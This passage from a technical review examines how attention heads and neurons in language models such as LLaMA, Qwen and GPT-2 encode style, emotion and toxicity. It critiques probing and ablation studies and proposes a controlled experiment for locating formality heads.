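Copying is as much of a problem here as it was with "good". When Lai and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA-3 to make polite sentences impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. Heads that repeat the source text, as L10H1 seems to do in GPT-2, may well be suppressing heads in style tasks too, but Lai and colleagues studied neurons, not heads.

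### Measuring a style

Instead of the logit difference, researchers can track the projection onto a direction $v$ that separates one style from another, like the sentiment direction. The arithmetic of direct attribution stays the same, so each head still has a positive or negative share. However, $v$ comes from examples and may have no effect on what the model writes, unlike $d$, which comes from the unembedding and has a known effect on two words.

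Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a text's style from a head's output. Its accuracy on new examples measures how easily one can read the style from that head.

Both measures look inside the model. To judge the finished text, researchers usually run a separate style classifier on it, along with checks on meaning and fluency, because a model could satisfy the classifier by scattering "thou" and "doth" through nonsense. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, present DRESS, a method that makes a chatbot answer in the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They combine three scores:

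$$\text{overall} = \text{SI} \times \text{SP} \times \text{FS}, \qquad \text{FS} = \frac{1}{1 + \log \text{PPL}}$$

Style intensity (SI) is the share of answers that the classifier assigns to the target style. Semantic preservation (SP) is the average cosine similarity between the edited and unedited answers. Perplexity (PPL) is high when the unedited model assigns the text a low probability. On the Shakespeare questions, DRESS scores 0.995 × 0.733 × 0.396, or about 0.289.

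Multiplying the scores prevents a model from doing well by changing nothing. An unchanged answer would have perfect preservation but a style intensity near zero, so the product would also be near zero. Preservation alone can mislead, as Lai and colleagues found when the unmodified LLaMA-3 scored well on it largely by copying. None of these scores can be divided among individual heads, so researchers can only use them to test heads they have already picked by other means.

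### Heads that carry an emotion

The most detailed head-level work on tone is *Do LLMs “Feel”?*. Its main experiments use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini generate 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told it to avoid emotional words. Llama then responded to each of the 480 descriptions six times, once per emotion, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger".

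The six runs on one description differ only in the emotion the instruction names. To isolate that difference, the researchers took the stream at the last token of the prompt, $x_{g,e}$ for description $g$ and emotion $e$, and subtracted the average over the six emotions. In essence, the direction for an emotion is the average of what remains:

$$v_e \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\Big(x_{g,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} x_{g,e'}\Big)$$

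Adding these directions to the stream in layers 11 to 20 produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of replies on a separate test set, even though the prompts contained no emotional instruction. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements.

To rank the heads of a layer, the researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the projection onto $v_e$ fell. They describe this as causal analysis, but as they measure the projection right after the attention sublayer, no later component has responded to the removal yet. The change is then exactly

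$$\Delta s = -\langle \mathrm{head},\, v_e\rangle$$

which is direct attribution with an emotion direction in place of $d$. The calculation also yields candidates for suppressing heads, because $\Delta s$ is positive for any head that writes against the emotion. The researchers kept only the heads with the largest falls and do not report the others.

On the test set, they then zeroed between one and eight of the top-ranked heads in every layer at once and added up the projections over all layers. In Llama, the total fell steeply with the first few heads and then levelled off, while zeroing random heads had little effect. In the opposite experiment, they dropped the emotional instruction and added to each selected head its average pattern for that emotion. Doing this to a few heads per layer was enough to raise the projection strongly.

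The ablation results are much less convincing for the second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Heads removed per layer | Fall for the top-ranked heads, lowest to highest of six emotions | Fall for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 to 153 | 129 |
| 4 | 241 to 355 | 210 |
| 8 | 434 to 562 | 323 |

With one head per layer, random heads lowered the score more than the top-ranked heads did for every emotion except surprise. With eight heads per layer, random heads still caused over 60% of the average fall, so most of the effect could come from general damage to the model. Adding patterns to one top-ranked head per layer produced gains of 17 to 112, compared with about 1 for a random head, so this method separated the two groups better.

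In the final test, the researchers assembled a circuit for each emotion, with a budget of ten components for each of Llama's 56 sublayers. Adding the emotion's pattern to these neurons and heads produced the right emotion in 99.65% of replies, slightly more than instructing the model directly (98.96%). In Qwen, the same method reached only 66.18% at double strength, compared with about 92% for instructions. Because the circuits contain neurons as well as heads, neither circuit result measures the effect of the heads alone.

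The researchers also found that circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.454 in their heads and 0.056 in their neurons. They conclude that emotions share attention pathways but have separate neurons. Some of this contrast would arise by chance, because a layer has a few dozen heads and thousands of neurons, so two random sets of ten heads would overlap far more than two random sets of ten neurons.

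Qwen's results contain a hint of opposition. Its circuit for sadness succeeded in 96% of cases after a bad outcome but 32% after a good one, and its circuit for happiness succeeded in 60% after a bad outcome and 100% after a good one. The sentiment of the events seems to work against an emotion that doesn't fit them, much as "good" in the prompt works against "bad". It is unknown which heads, if any, are responsible.

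### What a probe leaves open

Ma and colleagues used probes to choose the heads that DRESS edits. They collected answers in the target style, had GPT-4 rewrite them in ordinary language, and did the reverse for general questions, so that each pair differed mainly in style. For every head in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, they recorded the output $u$ at the last token of the answer and trained a probe on four fifths of the data:

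$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \theta, u\rangle}}$$

On the remaining fifth, no stage of the model stood out in average accuracy. Every layer had some highly accurate heads and some less accurate ones. DRESS edits the 64 most accurate heads.

This spread looks quite different from the few late heads in the sentiment task, but probe accuracy doesn't measure a head's effect on the output. If a head's output reversed sign in every text, a probe with $-\theta$ in place of $\theta$ would be just as accurate, but the head would push the model's words the other way. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish an amplifying head from a suppressing one. L7H5 and L10H1 in GPT-2 would probably both do well on a sentiment probe, because one reads the label and the other reads "good", yet they have opposite effects on the answer.

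A head can also pass the test without affecting the answer. If its output is (1, 0) for formal text and (−1, 0) for informal text, a probe will be right every time. But the head has no influence on formality if later layers and the unembedding respond only to the second number.

Another problem is that Ma and colleagues measure the heads after the whole answer, when the text already contains "thou" or "verily". Their probes show which heads represent the style of text the model has already processed, and different heads may determine the next word. In *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a probe could tell the six emotion vectors apart perfectly in layer 0, the first layer, probably because attention had picked up the word "anger" or "fear" from the instruction. Layer 0 is much too early for the model to have worked out an angry reply.

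The success of DRESS does not show what its 64 heads normally do either. The method adds a target-style vector to each head's output, so it tests how later layers respond to that vector, not to the head's own output. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, also edits 64 heads selected by a probe, but it achieved a style intensity of 84.7% on *Dream of the Red Chamber* questions, compared with 97.0% for DRESS. DRESS probably scores higher because of how it edits the heads, keeping only the 16 main directions of difference between the styles and adjusting the strength at every token. Ma and colleagues do not compare their 64 heads with 64 random ones.

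Removing heads tests a probe's ranking more directly. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed heads from LLaMA-3-8B in order of a probe's accuracy and, separately, in order of a score meant to capture causes. The score is the probability that a text is toxic with a given feature of the head and would not be toxic without it. They estimate this probability from recorded outputs with a statistical model, so removing heads is also the main test of the score.

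| Heads removed | Toxicity, causal score | Perplexity, causal score | Toxicity, probe | Perplexity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

When heads were ranked by causal score, toxicity fell steadily and was down 16.4% at 36 heads. With the probe's ranking, toxicity rose and fell, and perplexity had more than doubled by the end, so the probe's ranking included heads needed for ordinary text. The rise at 12 heads could easily be noise, since it is only 0.008 and the researchers report a margin of 0.034 for the unmodified model's score. If the rise is real, some of those heads may normally reduce toxicity.

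### Rankings that ignore the sign

The main term of the causal score is the square of a head's estimated association with toxicity, so a head that makes toxic text less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. Toxicity fell when Wang and colleagues removed the top heads together, so the heads that promoted it must have had a larger combined effect than any that suppressed it. This result does not show how many of each there were.

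Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, whose toxicity experiment came up earlier as an example of good controls, rank heads in a way that has the same limitation. They start from a list of toxic words and approximate each head's outputs $H$ as a combination of those words' unembedding vectors $D$:

$$H \approx W D$$

A head ranks highly if this combination accounts for much of the variation in its output. The coefficients in $W$ can be negative, so a copy-suppressing head that lowers toxic words would score as highly as a head that raises them. The signs in $W$ could help separate the two kinds of head, but the researchers inverted all the selected heads in Mistral-7B together.

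Their controls are still the best ones to copy in a style experiment. They used ten control sets, each with the same number of heads in the same layers as the selected set, but none of the selected heads. Inverting 32 random heads multiplied the number of toxic replies by 1.13 on one set of prompts and by 0.95 on another. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which reports the same experiment, suggests that random selection may disrupt heads that favour non-toxic text, which would make them suppressing heads for toxicity. The evidence for this is weak because toxic replies fell on the second set of prompts, and nobody has identified the heads.

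Other recent studies are too coarse, or their results too weak, to show whether heads divide the work of changing style in the same way. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) scales down the whole attention or MLP output of selected layers, which would reduce amplifying and suppressing heads alike. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examines individual heads and covers formality, which is convenient to study in translation because it can depend on a single word, such as "du" or "Sie" in German. But the formality results on the smaller models had low statistical significance, and the study left formality out of its tests on a further model.

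### Neurons for the old style and the new

Lai and colleagues come closest to the division Nguyen and colleagues describe. They ran LLaMA-3-8B on texts in two styles, listed the most active MLP neurons for each, and removed the neurons that appeared on both lists. This left source-style neurons, for the style of the original text, and target-style neurons, for the requested style. The removal matters because an earlier selection method produced lists for Democratic and Republican political text that overlapped by nearly 95%.

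They then switched off each group while the model rewrote sentences. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style.

| Change | Nothing off | Source neurons off | Target neurons off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| Formal to informal | 11.2 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 73.5 |
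| Polite to impolite | 14.8 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

In all four rows, source-style neurons behave like suppressing components and target-style neurons like amplifying ones. But the gains from switching off source neurons are small, from 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, and this experiment has no control with random neurons. Perplexity also rose when either group was switched off. Lai and colleagues explain that the model tended to string together words of the remaining style without forming fluent sentences. To fix this, they had to change how the model chose its words. They also applied their full method to toxicity, politics, authorship and sentiment.

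The style neurons for formality and toxicity were concentrated in the last few layers, whereas Ma and colleagues found style-sensitive heads throughout their model. These results are compatible if heads in all layers respond to style and MLP layers near the end convert that information into word choices, although the studies used different models, styles and measures.

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) ranked 32,768 late-layer neurons in GPT-2 Medium by how differently they responded to Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to GPT-4's imitations of it. Removing the top neuron in layer 21 lowered a style score by 13.4%, and removing five lowered it by 8.0%, but removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose can interfere with writing it.

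The evidence for that conclusion, which would support the warning about probes, is poor. The score combines short words, sentence length and commas, so badly written text can score well. The paper includes no sample of the prose after ablation. The sample from the unmodified model follows Melville's own next sentence almost word for word, which leaves little room for improvement by any sensible standard. The abstract gives the largest difference between the two kinds of text as 1.4 standard deviations, but a table gives 3.12. The ranking again ignores the sign, so the 50 neurons may include some that respond more to the imitation.

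### How to test formality

A better test of formality would start with matched sentences, such as those in GYAFC, the dataset that Lai and colleagues used. One prompt could be "Informal: Sorry about that. Formal: ___", with a second version that ends in "Informal:" and a third that has an unrelated source sentence. Researchers could then change the label or the source without changing anything else.

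To measure the result over several tokens, they can supply complete answers and record how probable the model finds them. For an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, the average log-probability is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_{<t})$$

This also works for changes that the model seldom makes unprompted, such as from formal to informal. Comparing only a formal answer with the original sentence would repeat a weakness of the sentiment task, where the undesired word was always the one in the prompt. A third answer avoids this. For "Sorry about that.", the candidates could be "I apologize for the inconvenience." (formal), "My bad." (informal but new) and the original itself (a copy). The style score is $\ell(\text{formal}) - \ell(\text{informal})$ and the copying score is $\ell(\text{copy}) - \ell(\text{informal})$. With invented numbers:

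| | Formal | Informal | Copy | Style score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | −2.6 | −3.1 | −1.2 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Without head A | −2.6 | −3.1 | −1.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Without head B | −3.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.9 |

Head B promotes formal language. Head A promotes copying, which suppresses the style change because the copy is the formal answer's main competitor. The style score alone would not show this effect. Only changes in the scores are informative, because their levels depend on the sentences chosen.

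Attribution can narrow down the heads before any intervention. For a small change in a head's output, and leaving normalisation aside, the effect on the log-probability of token $y_t$ is the dot product of that change with

$$u_{y_t} - \sum_{w} P_t(w)\, u_w$$

This vector replaces $d$ and uses the probability-weighted average of all words instead of one undesired word. A head's share is the dot product of its output with this vector, averaged over the answer. The share is approximate but good enough for choosing candidates. Researchers should keep both the heads with the most negative shares and those with the most positive, since ranking by size alone would mix the two.

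Patching then tests the candidates. With the formal answer held fixed, one would take a head's output from the run with the label "Informal" and insert it into the run with the label "Formal", at every position from which the model predicts a token of the answer. If the style score falls, the head carries label information that supports the change. To find copying heads, one has to change the source sentence instead. Because the Qwen results show that a large effect can be misleading on its own, every patch needs a comparison with at least ten sets of random heads from the same layers, on sentences not used to choose the candidates.

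Running the test in both directions would separate heads that serve the request from heads with a fixed preference:

| What the head does | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the requested label | amplifies | amplifies |
| Copies the source sentence | suppresses | suppresses |
| Always favours formal words | amplifies | suppresses |

An average over both directions, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, could completely hide the last kind of head. As a final check, researchers should have the model write its own answers while they scale the candidate heads by factors between 0 and 2, and measure style, meaning, fluency and the share of exact copies. Formality would show the same division as sentiment if researchers reliably found heads of the first two kinds, and if strengthening the label heads or weakening the copying heads made the rewrites more formal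 without damaging them.
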